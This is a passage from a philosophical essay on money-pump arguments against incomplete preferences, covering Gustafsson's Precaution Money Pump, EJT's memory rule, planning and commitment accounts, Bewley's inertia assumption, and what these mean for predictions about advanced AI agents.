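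If Hillary finishes the canal because of what she has already spent, she does something she would otherwise think not worth doing. The coffee drinker, by contrast, gives up nothing she prefers by keeping her coffee. She uses the lost tea only to decide between two drinks she does not rank.

Yan accepts that she may consider the lost tea. Andersson and Herlitz, in *Value Incommensurability*, similarly point out that when some criteria fail to rank two options, others can be considered, such as which option fits best with one's previous choices. But if she is merely *allowed* to consider the lost tea, she is also allowed to ignore it and swap. Swapping is a mistake only if she is *required* to consider it. The Rationality-Availability Principle rules out such a requirement, because nothing in the comparison between the coffee and the tea now on offer favours the coffee.

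Yan argues that such a requirement is implausible by changing the canal example so that finishing and stopping are equally good. Hillary may then use her past spending to break the tie, just as she may toss a coin, but it would be too strong to say that she must.

This seems right about Hillary, but we can't learn much from it about agents with gaps. If she is indifferent between finishing and stopping, then by Transitivity she can't prefer an alternative to one without also preferring it to the other. For example, if she would rather never have started than stop now, she would also rather never have started than finish. Either both of her options are dominated or neither is, so looking back cannot help her choose between them. Looking back can help an agent that turned down B for A and can now take B−, because keeping A avoids a dominated outcome and taking B− does not.

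The comparison with sunk costs therefore gives little independent support to the Rationality-Availability Principle. People who honour sunk costs usually harm their own future interests, whereas an agent that keeps A does not. Yan can still ask why an option that no longer exists should matter, but that question is about the principle itself, and calling it a fallacy to look back assumes an answer to it.

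### Acting for the sake of the past

In *Sunk costs, rationality, and acting for the sake of the past* (2004), Thomas Kelly questions whether it is always irrational to give weight to the past. Marginal Revolution's *When is it rational to honor sunk costs?* (2004) quotes one of the paper's examples. If other people have made great sacrifices for a valuable goal, you might prefer that their sacrifices not be in vain. You would then have a reason to help achieve the goal, because that could redeem their sacrifices.

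Crooked Timber's *Sunk Costs* (2004) observes that Kelly is mainly defending actions that people usually describe as honouring sunk costs. Someone who acts to redeem a sacrifice can no longer affect the sacrifice itself, but can still affect whether it was in vain. Kauppinen's *Prudence, Sunk Costs, and the Temporally Extended Self* (2020) makes a related argument about our own projects. Kauppinen agrees that caring about sunk costs is irrational, but argues that past investments aren't sunk while we can still change their significance for our lives as agents with long-term goals.

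Doody (2019) argues that because people want others to see them as good teammates, they have reason to act in ways that fit a plausible story in which they have not suffered what he calls "diachronic misfortune". This sometimes gives them a reason to honour sunk costs. A person who swaps A for B− after turning down B would struggle to tell such a story.

All three accounts give many people a good reason to avoid dominated sequences. But each adds a concern, either for redeeming the past, for the shape of one's life or for one's reputation. For an agent with one of these concerns, B− after turning down B may be worse than B− on its own, and the agent may no longer have a gap between B− and A. The agent in the trees cares only about which good it ends up with, so Kelly's argument doesn't show that it has made a mistake.

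### Intentions, plans and commitments

People who choose between unranked options often intend to stick with the one they pick. A government that starts with healthcare reform, for example, normally intends to finish it. Perhaps switching is a mistake because it goes against this intention.

Broome argues that an intention is not a reason to act, using an objection he credits to Michael Bratman. Suppose you have no reason for or against doing something, and you happen to decide to do it. If intentions were reasons, you would now have a reason to do it and none against, so you ought to do it. But it is implausible that merely deciding could make this true. Broome calls this *bootstrapping* a reason into existence.

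Even if an intention did provide a reason, that reason might be too weak to help an agent with a wide gap. In the two-scale example, the enjoyment score of A = (10, 4) would have to be five points higher before the agent preferred A to B− = (3, 9), so a small extra reason to keep A would not close the gap.

Broome still thinks that intentions place rational constraints on us. *Have We Reason to Do as Rationality Requires?* (Broome 2005) discusses the requirement that if you intend an end and believe that some means is necessary for it, you intend the means. You can satisfy this requirement either by intending the means or by giving up the end, so it doesn't follow that you have a reason to take the means just because you intend the end. Broome is agnostic about whether we always have a reason to do what rationality requires.

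The same reasoning applies to an agent that has chosen A and intends to keep it. It would be incoherent to take B− while still intending to keep A, but not to drop the intention and then take B−. According to an AI-generated abstract of Broome's 2001 chapter, he holds that we must act on an intention unless we deliberately repudiate it, but that we need no reason to repudiate it. If this is accurate, Abraham would be irrational to turn back at the mountain while still intending to go through with the sacrifice, but not if he deliberately changed his mind first. He would end up with the worse outcome in both cases.

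Bratman thinks people who make plans are subject to further norms. In *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, Bratman (2017) describes how earlier plans settle practical questions and guide later action. In *Rational Planning Agency*, he defends norms for plans, including consistency and stability over time. Planning helps people with limited resources organise their lives, but he thinks this is not enough to explain why the norms apply in each particular case. His further explanation is that the norms track what it takes for planning agents to govern themselves, both at a time and over time.

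Bratman's account is an alternative to Hedden's view because it allows a person to do well or badly over time as well as at each moment. On this account, someone who keeps abandoning healthcare reform for criminal justice reform and back again could be failing to govern themselves, even if each switch looks fine in isolation. DiGiovanni, in *Against dynamic consistency*, sides with Hedden and warns against treating intentions as binding commitments, since the person could still have decided otherwise later. This is true, but Bratman's account only requires that there be something wrong with breaking plans too easily, and it gives a reason to think so for agents that make plans.

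Chang (2009), in *Voluntarist reasons and the sources of normativity*, argues that we can create reasons for ourselves by willing some considerations to be reasons, and that this can sometimes give us most reason to do one thing rather than another. In *Commitments, Reasons, and the Will*, she gives the example of Harry, who is $50 short of the price of a Broadway ticket. You don't generally have a reason to pay for a stranger's ticket, but you may well have one if Harry is your friend or lover. Chang argues that in committed relationships, the commitment itself grounds such special reasons.

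If Chang is right, an agent that commits itself to A could gain a new reason to keep A. Taking B− could then be a mistake even under the Rationality-Availability Principle, because the commitment would change how the available options compare. Broome's objection to bootstrapping applies to this proposal. In *Do We Have Normative Powers?*, Chang acknowledges that the power to create reasons by willing seems mysterious, and argues that social practices, moral principles, human interests and values each fail to explain it adequately.

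Yan excludes this solution by assuming that the agent can neither will itself to have complete preferences nor make commitments that change its later preferences. The assumption would be questionable for someone who has devoted years to a career, but it is reasonable for an agent that got A by tossing a coin. Such an agent has no commitment to A, so neither Chang's account nor Bratman's explains why it should refuse B−.

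## Do such losses show that rational preferences must be complete?

Gustafsson agrees with Yan that an agent does nothing irrational when it swaps B for A−. But he thinks the agent had already made a mistake by giving up A. In his 2022 book *Money-Pump Arguments*, he builds on this view to argue that rational agents have no preferential gaps.

Gustafsson looks for a tree in which an agent with gaps can't prevent the loss by being careful, because a defender of gaps could respond to any other tree by advising the agent to be careful. He then applies a principle he calls Preferential Invulnerability. According to this principle, if some possible situation would force an agent with certain preferences to violate a requirement of rationality, those preferences are irrational in every situation. The idea is that whether you are rational shouldn't depend on which situations you happen to face,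 so it doesn't matter how unlikely the tree is.

Besides Completeness, the axioms of expected utility theory are Transitivity, Independence and Continuity. Under Independence, an agent that prefers X to Y must also prefer a chance of X to the same chance of Y when the gambles are otherwise identical. Continuity roughly rules out outcomes that are infinitely better than others. EJT points out that Gustafsson's arguments for all three axioms assume that the agent's preferences are complete. Gustafsson had already argued in *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* (2016) that the money pump for Transitivity fails if rational preferences may be incomplete. So if his argument for Completeness fails, his arguments for the other three are weaker too.

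### Why giving up A is the mistake

Gustafsson's diagnosis of the single-souring tree uses four principles:

- *Unexploitability:* an agent that knows the whole tree does not end up with a soured version of what it would have had by refusing every offer.
- *Rational Decomposition:* if a series of choices violates a requirement of rationality, and the agent's beliefs and preferences are not themselves irrational, at least one of the choices is irrational.
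- *Decision-Tree Separability:* what is rational at a node depends only on what the agent can still reach from there.
- *Future-Choice Independence:* what is rational at a node does not depend on what the agent will in fact choose later, although it may depend on what the agent expects to choose.

Suppose the agent starts with A, swaps it for B at node 1 and takes A− at node 2.

1. The agent could have kept A by refusing both offers, so the series violates Unexploitability.
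2. If the agent's beliefs and preferences are in order, Rational Decomposition implies that one of the two swaps was irrational.
3. At node 2 the agent could only choose between B and A−, and it has no preference between them. By Decision-Tree Separability, taking A− was not irrational, so giving up A was.
4. By Future-Choice Independence, whether it was rational to give up A cannot depend on what happened at node 2. It is therefore irrational to give up A even if the agent then keeps B.

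Gustafsson supports step 2 by arguing that we never choose a whole series at once. If a ban on a series banned none of the individual choices in it, the ban would not steer the agent away from the loss at any particular moment.

Gustafsson supports step 3 by asking which choice the agent should regret. At node 1 the agent turned down A, which it prefers to A−, whereas at node 2 it turned down only B, which it does not prefer to A−. He also considers the view that the agent should assume its earlier choices were rational. On that view, an agent that gave up A must have been aiming for B, so it should take B at node 2. He replies that A is a sunk cost by then, and that it is hard to explain why the rationality of an earlier choice should matter at node 2.

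Step 4 is the most surprising, and Gustafsson did not always accept it. In 2016 he held that giving up A is irrational if the agent later takes A−, but permissible if the agent later takes B. He now rejects that view because it makes the rationality of a choice depend on future events.

Martin Peterson reached the opposite conclusion about the first swap in a 2007 argument against the idea that options can be on a par. He held that an agent may choose either of two such options, so accepting the first swap must be permissible. Gustafsson replies that Peterson implicitly assumes an agent that ignores what comes next. Such an agent may see no difference between giving up A for B and giving up A for a later choice between B and A−, but an agent with foresight can see one.

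To cover cases without an exploiter, Gustafsson also assumes a broader principle, the Irrationality of Single Sourings. Under this principle, an agent acts irrationally if it knowingly passes up A for a choice between A− and something else, and then takes A−. Broome's Abraham does this if he sets out for the mountain and turns back. By step 4, Abraham should not set out at all, even if he would go through with the sacrifice. This is a serious drawback, since Abraham does not prefer staying at home to the sacrifice. On this argument, pursuing the sacrifice is impermissible only because he could permissibly change his mind on the way.

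### Precautionary backward induction

Gustafsson also proposes a more general rule, which he calls *precautionary backward induction* and supports with what he describes as a slightly less conclusive argument. An outcome of an option is *rationally allowed* if the agent could reach it by taking the option and then making no irrational choices. It is irrational to choose X over Y if both of these hold:

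- some rationally allowed outcome of X is worse, by the agent's preferences, than some rationally allowed outcome of Y; and
- no rationally allowed outcome of Y is worse than any rationally allowed outcome of X.

In other words, the agent avoids an option that could turn out worse than the alternative but could not turn out better. The rule gives these results for the first choice in each of the three small trees.

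| Tree | One option | The other option | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-souring | keep A: A | give up A: B or A− | keep A, because A− is worse than A |
| Single-sweetening | keep A: A | give up A: B or A+ | give up A, because A is worse than A+ |
| Four-outcome | choose A: A or B− | choose B: B or A− | none, because B− is worse than B and A− is worse than A |

The rule therefore prevents a dominated outcome in the first two trees but not in the four-outcome tree.

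The rule also doesn't account for the size of the possible loss. Suppose choosing A could lead to a version of B that is three points worse on both scales, while choosing B could lead only to A−. The rule still doesn't favor either choice, although the agent could lose much more by choosing A.

The Irrationality of Single Sourings applies only where the agent could have had the better outcome immediately, and in the four-outcome tree neither first choice secures such an outcome. If Gustafsson could apply steps 1 to 4 to this tree, choosing A would be irrational because it can lead to B−, and choosing B would be irrational because it can lead to A−. An agent with gaps would then have no rational first choice. Gustafsson does not extend the principle to cover this tree, for the reason he drew from the endless series of money offers, so he needs a tree in which the agent pays for something it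 could have kept for free.

### The Precaution Money Pump

The agent starts with A and gets up to four offers. If it accepts one, it receives no more.

| Node | Offer | If the agent refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A− = (9, 3) | it goes on to node 2 |
| 2 | A−− = (8, 2) | it goes on to node 3 |
| 3 | B = (4, 10) | it goes on to node 4 |
| 4 | B− = (3, 9) | it keeps A = (10, 4) |

An agent that uses precautionary backward induction starts from the last offer.

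- *Node 4:* it has a gap between B− and A, so it might choose either.
- *Node 3:* refusing B could lead to B−, which is worse than B, or to A, which it does not prefer to B. It therefore takes B.
- *Node 2:* refusing A−− leads to B, because the agent would take B at node 3. It has a gap between A−− and B, so it might choose either.
- *Node 1:* refusing A− could lead to A−−, which is worse than A−, or to B, which it does not prefer to A−. It therefore takes A−.

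The agent accepts the first offer and ends up one point worse off on each scale than if it had refused all four. Given its preferences and this way of looking ahead, it could not rationally have done otherwise, so this is a forcing money pump.

At node 3, the agent would take B to avoid the risk of B−, so it would never get to the end of the tree and keep A. At node 1, it then gives up one point on each scale to avoid the risk of losing two.

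An agent with no foresight would do better. If it compared each offer only with the A it held, it would refuse A− and A−−, which are plainly worse. If it tossed a coin to decide on each of the last two offers, it would end up with B half the time, A a quarter of the time and B−, which is dominated, a quarter of the time. The cautious agent always ends up with a dominated outcome. This shows that the loss comes from combining gaps in preferences with a particular kind of caution, though it doesn't refute Gustafsson, who thinks rational agents should look ahead.

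A standard objection to backward induction also applies here. The agent can reach node 4 only by refusing B at node 3, which is irrational according to the argument, so it is unclear why the agent should expect to choose rationally afterward. Gustafsson answers with a proof that assumes rationality, and trust in it, only at nodes the agent can reach without choosing irrationally.

1. Suppose the agent can reach all four nodes in this way. Then it might take either option at node 4, so refusing B at node 3 is irrational. But the agent must refuse B to reach node 4, which contradicts the supposition.
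2. Suppose it can reach nodes 2 and 3 in this way. By the previous step, at least one of the refusals at nodes 1 to 3 is irrational, so it must be the one at node 3. The agent would therefore take B there, and might take A−− at node 2. This makes refusing A− at node 1 irrational, which is again a contradiction.
3. Suppose it can reach node 2 in this way. One of the refusals at nodes 1 and 2 is then irrational, and it must be the one at node 2. The agent would therefore take A−− there. But it prefers A− to A−−, so refusing A− at node 1 is irrational, which is another contradiction.

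The agent must therefore take A− at node 1. Gustafsson adds that an exploiter could make the loss much larger by linking many such trees in a series, with gradually smaller payments, and offering at the start to go away for a large sum. This version requires the gaps to remain when amounts of money change slightly.

### Should we reject the gaps or one of the principles?

Gustafsson and Yan start from similar principles but draw opposite conclusions. Rational Decomposition resembles Yan's Sequence-Constituent Principle, and both hold that only the options still available should matter. Yan keeps these principles and rejects the principle against dominated series, whereas Gustafsson denies that rational preferences can be incomplete.

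This also explains why Rational Decomposition does not apply to agents whose preferences are irrational. If gaps are irrational, an agent can end up with a dominated outcome without making any irrational choice, because its preferences are irrational throughout. Gustafsson can therefore agree with Yan that neither swap in the four-outcome tree is irrational in itself.

Which of them is right depends partly on how plausible gaps are in single choices, where Maximality seems to give an agent with gaps adequate guidance. In *Small amendment arguments*, van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) study the small-improvement argument and two close relatives, and derive the conditions under which these arguments reveal incompleteness. They conclude that the arguments need not reveal any problem for the possibility of rational choice, and suggest that such a problem may arise only if the underlying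 relation is complete. Their result doesn't settle what happens over several choices, but it makes it harder to assume from the start that gaps are a defect. The argument for completeness therefore has to rest mostly on Gustafsson's principles.

### How much must a gap survive?

The Precaution Money Pump requires the agent to keep a gap after two sourings of A and after one souring of B. Gustafsson derives both conditions from the symmetry requirement described earlier, under which a gap that survives a souring of one option should also survive some souring of the other.

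Without this symmetry, the pump does not work. Suppose an agent's preferential gap between A and B remains when A is worsened to A− or A−−, but closes as soon as B gets any worse, so that the agent prefers A to B−. It would keep A at node 4, so at node 3 it could permissibly take either B or A. At node 2 it would refuse A−−, because A is better and B is not worse. It would refuse A− at node 1 for the same reason, and end up with A or B.

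Gustafsson discusses one possible exception to the symmetry. Someone may be unable to compare existing with never having existed, and it is unclear what a slightly worse version of never having existed would be. He answers that we can restrict the theory to prospects whose possible outcomes the agent might face in some decision. This seems reasonable, and in ordinary cases, such as choices between careers or between drinks, we can easily make either option slightly worse.

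Narrow gaps offer only limited protection. The agent that admits weights between 0.45 and 0.55 for income prefers A to B− when each souring removes a full point on both scales, so it avoids the loss in the version above. If each souring removes only a fifth of a point, all the necessary gaps reappear and the cautious agent loses a fifth of a point on each scale.

The argument is about insensitivity to small losses rather than gaps as such. If we took an agent that satisfies expected utility theory and replaced all its indifference with gaps, it would be no easier to exploit. Gustafsson therefore treats a gap that closes after any souring as if it were indifference. Conversely, someone whose indifference survived small sourings could be exploited by a version of the same pump. For example, they might be indifferent between free trips to Austin and Boston, and still indifferent when the Boston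 trip costs a dollar, even though they prefer the free Boston trip to the one that costs a dollar.

### The agent that knows how it will choose

Suppose the agent in the single-souring tree has a rule for choosing between options it does not rank, and is certain that the rule will lead it to take B at node 2. It then knows that if it gives up A, it will end up with B. Since it has no preference between A and B, giving up A seems permissible.

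Gustafsson answers that his argument assumes nothing about what the agent expects, and that its premises are just as plausible when the agent is certain of taking B. He suspects that the objection seems convincing because people think it would be irrational for the agent to break its own rule. If so, taking A− at node 2 would be irrational, but this judgment would violate Decision-Tree Separability, since the agent has no preference between the two options in front of it.

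This answer is not convincing. The argument requires us to imagine an agent that is certain it will take B but unexpectedly takes A−, and then to call the whole series of choices irrational. But *Money-Pump Arguments* describes its main assumption as a ban on *knowingly* paying for what you could have kept for free. When this agent gave up A, it did not know or even suspect that it would take A−. When it took A−, it could no longer keep A. Someone could therefore deny that the series was irrational and reject the argument at step 1, without taking a position on Decision-Tree Separability.

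Rabinowicz proposed a related counterexample to Rational Decomposition. His agent is undecided between two complete rankings, one with B above A above A− and one with A above A− above B. Swapping A for B is right on the first ranking, and swapping B for A− is right on the second, but both rankings put A above A−. He therefore considers the series irrational but neither swap irrational. Gustafsson objected that this agent is simply short-sighted, and Rabinowicz suggested adding that the agent is wrongly confident that it will take B. Gustafsson replies, as before, that a ban on the series would not guide the agent at any moment. That is true, but an agent confident of taking B has no reason to think it needs such guidance when it gives up A.

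Being certain isn't always enough to avoid a loss in the Precaution Money Pump. What matters is how the agent breaks ties:

- If it always favours A-versions, it would keep A at nodes 3 and 4. It therefore refuses A− and A−− and ends up with A.
- If it always favours B-versions, it would take B− at node 4. It therefore takes B at node 3, having refused the first two offers because B was still to come.
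- If it would take B− at node 4 but A−− at node 2, it expects to end up with A−− if it refuses the first offer. It prefers A−, so it takes A− and loses.

In the last case, the agent loses by correctly predicting its own choices and acting on a strict preference, without any special caution. But the first two agents have the same preferences and avoid the loss, so these preferences alone do not force it. Precautionary backward induction would make the first two agents take A− anyway, because it requires an agent to consider every choice that would not be irrational, including those it is certain it won't make.

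### Sticking to a plan

A natural suggestion is that the agent should plan to keep A and then refuse every offer. Gustafsson discusses this as *resolute choice*, which means following a plan you have adopted even when you would have chosen differently without it. He distinguishes six versions and rejects all of them as replies to money-pump arguments.

Several versions of the planning response were designed for agents who would prefer to break their plans, such as the job candidate with cyclic preferences. In one version, such agents should follow the plan anyway. Gustafsson replies that it is irrational to act against your own all-things-considered preference. In another, they should change their preferences to match the plan. He thinks this concedes the argument, because preferences you must change to avoid a loss still look irrational. In a third, agents make it impossible to deviate once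 the plan is in place, as Odysseus did by having himself tied to the mast. Gustafsson objects that this adds an option to the decision tree, and that the agent might have to pay for it.

Agents could also care about how they reached an outcome, so that they prefer A− on its own to A− after giving up A. Their preferences would then cover more than the final goods, and some of the decision trees above might become impossible. Gustafsson thinks it is irrational to care for its own sake about whether you could have had something better, since by then you can no longer have it.

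An agent with gaps doesn't need any of this, because it never prefers to take B− rather than A. It could adopt what Gustafsson calls the Conservative Approach, which is to follow a plan unless you prefer to break it. He accepts that if rationality *required* this, his argument for Completeness would fail. At node 4 the agent would have to keep A as planned, so it could safely go on at node 3.

He replies that an agent with no preference for following its plan does nothing irrational by breaking it. Suppose the agent planned to keep A and has reached node 4. It has no preference between A and B−. At the start, it ruled out a plan ending in B− only because another plan would have led to B. B is no longer available at node 4, so this reason no longer applies.

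This is a good argument against *requiring* the agent to follow its plan, but the agent may need only to *expect* that it will. Gustafsson notes that Rabinowicz, who proposed the Conservative Approach, stresses that it is rational to expect to follow that approach later. An agent that has always stuck to its plans when it had no preference against them has good evidence that it will keep A at node 4. It can then refuse B at node 3 without expecting to end up with B−.

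The main disagreement is therefore about what an agent should take into account when it looks ahead. Ordinary backward induction uses predictions of what the agent will choose, while the precautionary version uses everything the agent could rationally choose, however unlikely. Caution makes sense for an agent that doesn't know how it will choose between A and B−, but it is much less clear why an agent that does know should give up something it values to avoid a choice it won't make.

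### Permission is not compulsion

EJT replies more directly that the single-souring tree is non-forcing, so it shows only that an agent with gaps in its preferences can lose, not that those preferences make it lose.

Gustafsson accepts this, which is why he constructs the Precaution Money Pump. In a note on that pump, EJT argues that it depends on Decision-Tree Separability. The agent takes B at node 3 because it might otherwise take B− at node 4, and it might do that only if it ignores having turned down B. An agent with a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option it has turned down would keep A instead. It would also refuse A−− at node 2 after turning down A−. It could therefore refuse all four offers without acting against its preferences.

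How much this proves depends on whether a rational agent must follow the policy. If not, a rational agent with gaps can still lose, as the coin-tossing agent in the single-souring tree does. But Gustafsson's argument requires more than the possibility of a loss, because Preferential Invulnerability rules out only preferences that *force* an agent to violate a requirement of rationality. If an agent can reliably follow such a policy while keeping its gaps, its preferences do not force such a violation.

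Gustafsson could object that following the policy is irrational because it gives weight to options that are no longer available. But the policy only decides between options the agent does not rank, and by his own account choosing either one is not irrational. He could more plausibly object that rationality does not guarantee that the agent will follow the policy. That is true, but whether the agent will follow it is a fact about the agent, which it may already know when it makes its first choice.

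### From rational agents to advanced AI

Gustafsson wants to show what rationality requires, while the AI safety writers whom EJT criticises want to predict what sufficiently advanced artificial agents will be like. These writers have often argued that such agents will behave as if they maximise expected utility, because agents that didn't would pursue dominated strategies.

These conclusions need different premises. Decision-Tree Separability is the principle that lost options make no difference to what is *rational*. To predict what advanced agents will do, we would need to assume that lost options make no difference to what those agents are *disposed to choose*. EJT calls this Decision-Tree Separability* and thinks it is easy to doubt. It is false if any sufficiently advanced agent follows the policy just described, and such an agent has a good reason to follow it, since the policy lets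 the agent avoid losses without ever acting against its preferences.

This objection is fair even if Gustafsson is right about rationality, because a machine could follow a rule that philosophers consider arbitrary and still avoid every loss from money pumps. One agent that follows the policy would disprove a claim about all advanced agents, but it would not show that such agents are common or that training tends to produce them.

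A reader made a similar point in a comment on the essay, arguing that hardly anyone believes every advanced AI will maximise expected utility exactly. The reader said an AI could be extremely powerful and deviate from the theory only in some tiny way that never matters, and asked for a concrete example of a highly intelligent, economically useful system with incomplete preferences. EJT answered that the essay disputes a weaker claim, which is that any agent that cannot be represented as maximising expected utility will pursue a dominated strategy in at least one situation. No theorem establishes this claim, and the money-pump arguments for it depend on premises that may be false given an agent's actual policies.

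Preferential Invulnerability also matters less for predictions about AI. Gustafsson needs only one possible decision tree to judge a set of preferences irrational, and he does not claim that anyone is likely to face it. Someone deciding whether to build an AI with preferential gaps needs to know which trees it is likely to face, how it will break ties in them, and whether it will do so consistently.

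## Does it help to remember rejected options or to keep what one has?

An agent with preferential gaps needs a consistent way to choose when its preferences don't settle the choice. It could remember the options it has turned down and avoid choosing anything worse than one of them. Or it could keep what it has until it is offered something strictly better. Each of these simple rules prevents some dominated outcomes but not all.

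### The memory rule

EJT recommends a policy, here called the *memory rule*, under which an agent never chooses an option it strictly disprefers to one it has already turned down.

In the single-souring tree, an agent that swaps A for B has turned down A. When it then has to choose between B and A−, it keeps B because it prefers A to A−. In the four-outcome tree, an agent that picks A has turned down B, so it refuses B− and keeps A. If it picks B, it refuses A− for the same reason. In both trees it ends up with A or B, and neither is dominated.

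The rule also stops the chain of swaps. The agent starts with A = (10, 4) and may accept the first swap, which gives it B− = (3, 9). The next offer is A−− = (8, 2), which is worse than the A it gave up, so the agent refuses it every time it is offered. The agent therefore makes at most one swap, which does not lead to a dominated outcome.

None of these refusals goes against the agent's preferences, since it has a gap between what it keeps and what it refuses.

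### Why the rule does not conflict with strict preferences

EJT argues that this holds generally if the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance which trades it will be offered, and it can use backward induction. The proof uses a tree in which the agent can take X at node 1 or go on to node 2, where it chooses between Y and Z.

1. An agent that knows the tree and looks ahead goes on to node 2 only if at least one of Y and Z is not worse than X.
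2. Suppose the rule then made the agent act against a strict preference. It would have to exclude Y, for being worse than X, and leave the agent with Z, although the agent prefers Y to Z.
3. By transitivity, Z is then worse than X as well.
4. So Y and Z are both worse than X, which contradicts step 1.

If the agent's preferences are transitive, the rule never excludes an option while allowing a worse one, because anything worse than the excluded option is also worse than the option that ruled it out. An agent with knowledge and foresight will always have at least one option that the rule allows.

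Without transitivity, the rule can require the agent to choose what it likes less. The job candidate with cyclic preferences prefers full professor to associate, associate to assistant, and assistant to full. Suppose the candidate turns down the full professorship in order to choose between the other two posts. The rule then excludes the associate post, because it is worse than the rejected full professorship, and leaves the assistant post, which the candidate likes less than the associate post.

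If the agent doesn't know the decision tree, the rule can exclude every option. For example, suppose a clarinettist turns down a job at a law firm to join an orchestra. The orchestra unexpectedly closes, and she must choose between a slightly worse legal job and no job. Both are worse than the offer she turned down, so the rule, taken literally, forbids both. EJT answers that we can blame such losses on the agent's ignorance or poor reasoning instead of its preferences. That is a good reply to an argument that her preferences are defective, but it doesn't tell her what to do. The obvious amendment is to fall back on Maximality when the rule excludes every option, so she would take the legal job.

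Foresight matters most in longer trees. Suppose the agent can take A or go on at node 1, can take B or go on at node 2, and must choose between A− and B− at node 3. If it turns down both A and B, the rule excludes A− because it is worse than A and B− because it is worse than B, so the agent has no permissible option left. The check in step 1 does not prevent this if the agent applies it to one node at a time, because when the agent turns down A it can still get B, which is not worse than A, and when it turns down B it can still get A−, which is not worse than B.

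EJT says the proof is easy to generalise to trees with more outcomes, which is true if the agent checks later outcomes against everything it has turned down. In a finite tree it can always do this. At each node it considers the reachable outcomes that are not worse than anything it has turned down, and heads for one to which it prefers none of the others. It cannot turn down anything better on the way, because a better outcome would have been among those it considered. Since the agent chooses among final outcomes instead of reacting to each offer, its policy is close to rules for choosing whole plans, such as the Caprice Rule.

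### What the wording leaves out

EJT concludes that the memory rule makes an agent immune to all possible money pumps for Completeness. This conclusion is too strong if it means the agent never ends up with a dominated outcome.

In the single-sweetening tree, an agent that keeps A has turned down only B, and A is not worse than B. The rule therefore permits the agent to stop at A, although it could have swapped twice to get A+. An agent that chooses by tossing a coin stops at A half the time, as it would without the rule.

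We could also read the rule more broadly, so that an agent that passes up a branch of the tree turns down every outcome on it. This sometimes changes what the agent may choose. Suppose one branch leads to a choice between A and B, and the other to a choice between A+ and B−. If the agent takes the first branch, it has turned down A+ on the broad reading and must then choose B, whereas the narrow reading allows it to choose A. Neither reading helps in the single-sweetening tree, because the rule covers only options the agent turned down *previously*, and there the agent passes up A+ by the same choice that keeps A.

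The rule's wording leaves the same loophole in Gustafsson's Precaution Money Pump, where the agent starts with A and is first offered A−. The agent hasn't turned anything down yet, so the rule cannot exclude A−. An agent with the rule can safely refuse all four offers, but it may also take B at the third. If it expects to take B, it is in effect choosing between A− now and B later. It has a preferential gap between those two, so it may take A− and end up with less than it started with.

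The rule therefore turns a forcing pump into a non-forcing one, but it does not guarantee a good outcome. The agent can fix this with precautionary backward induction, even though the same reasoning caused the original loss. Under the rule, refusing A− can lead only to A or B. Neither is worse than A−, and A is better, so this reasoning now requires the agent to refuse A−.

The rule also makes sense only if an "option" is a whole outcome, including everything else the agent gets. Suppose you turned down a hot jasmine tea yesterday because you wanted coffee, and today the café has only lukewarm jasmine tea. If options were drinks, the rule would forbid today's tea, since you prefer the hot one you turned down. That would be absurd, because having coffee yesterday doesn't stop you from enjoying a mediocre tea today. If options are whole outcomes, the rule can allow the tea, because coffee yesterday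 and lukewarm tea today need not be worse than any outcome you turned down.

### Trading only for something better

John Wentworth's essay *Why Subagents?* (2019) suggests a different policy, under which the agent trades only when it strictly prefers the offer to what it has. *Why Not Subagents?*, his later essay with Lorell, explains how this works using pizza toppings. The agent consists of two subagents, each with its own ranking and a veto, so it accepts a topping only if both prefer it to the current one. In the two-scale example, one subagent would rank options by income and the other by enjoyment, and a trade would go through only if both scores rose.

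Such an agent only makes trades that are improvements on both rankings, so it can never return to an option it gave up or end up with a worse version of one.

However, it misses improvements that it can reach only by switching between options separated by a preferential gap. The table compares the chance of a dominated outcome under the two rules and under Maximality alone, assuming the agent tosses a fair coin whenever the rule it follows permits both options.

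| Tree | Maximality alone | Memory rule | Status-quo rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-souring | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Four-outcome | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Chain of 20 offers | almost 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Single-sweetening | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

In the single-sweetening tree, the status-quo rule does worse than tossing a coin. The agent holds A and does not prefer B to A, so it keeps A and is never offered A+.

Looking ahead would not help the agent get A+. It can foresee that after taking B it would refuse A+, because it does not prefer A+ to B and its rule forbids the trade. Taking B would therefore leave it with B, which it does not prefer to A, so it keeps A. To get A+, it would have to make two trades that the rule forbids, even though together they would leave it one point better off on each scale.

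### Bewley's inertia assumption

Economists had studied the same idea much earlier. In *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, first circulated in 1986, Bewley (2002) drops Completeness from a standard theory of choice under uncertainty. His decision maker has a set of probability distributions instead of one, and prefers one gamble to another only if its expected value is higher under every distribution in the set. These probabilities work like the weights in the two-scale example. Bewley also adds an assumption of *inertia*, which means that decision makers stay with the status quo unless they prefer an alternative.

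Bewley wanted to explain, among other things, why people who disagree about the future so rarely bet on it. If each person has a range of probabilities in mind, a bet has to look good to both of them across their whole ranges, and few bets do.

He claims only that inertia is consistent with rationality, and he supports this with three versions of the assumption. He says explicitly that inertia does not follow from rationality, because choosing something incomparable to the status quo would be just as rational.

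In one version, the decision maker follows an undominated plan and does not foresee new alternatives. When one appears, they change the plan only if the new plan dominates the old one in the new situation. Their choice becomes the new starting point, so a series of surprise offers cannot lead them in a circle. If they foresee the offers, some of their choices might look intransitive, but Bewley notes that they still escape a money pump because the plan behind those choices is undominated. In that case, planning protects them without any help from inertia.

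Another version lets the decision maker anticipate the new alternatives. A plan has the *inertia property* if it uses a new alternative only where doing so is better, from that point on, than leaving it alone. Bewley proves that an undominated plan with this property exists, but he needs some strong assumptions. The payoffs from different alternatives must add up, the uncertainties about them must be independent, and what one alternative pays must not depend on what the decision maker did with the others. (There is also a technical condition on how payoffs distinguish the possible final states.)

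Bewley says trivial examples show that, without an independence assumption, there may be no undominated plan with the inertia property. The single-sweetening tree is such an example if we read the two scores as payoffs in two states of the world. Swapping A for B changes the payoffs by −6 and +6, and swapping B for A+ changes them by +7 and −5. With a wide enough range of probabilities, neither swap on its own is an improvement, so keeping A is the only plan with the inertia property. But that plan is dominated, because making both swaps adds one point in each state. Bewley's theorem does not cover this tree because the second swap is available only to someone who has made the first.

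Bewley's loosest version is for people who cannot plan for everything. When they become aware of a new alternative and have not planned how to react to it, they use it only if it looks like an improvement at that point. His example shows how this can go wrong.

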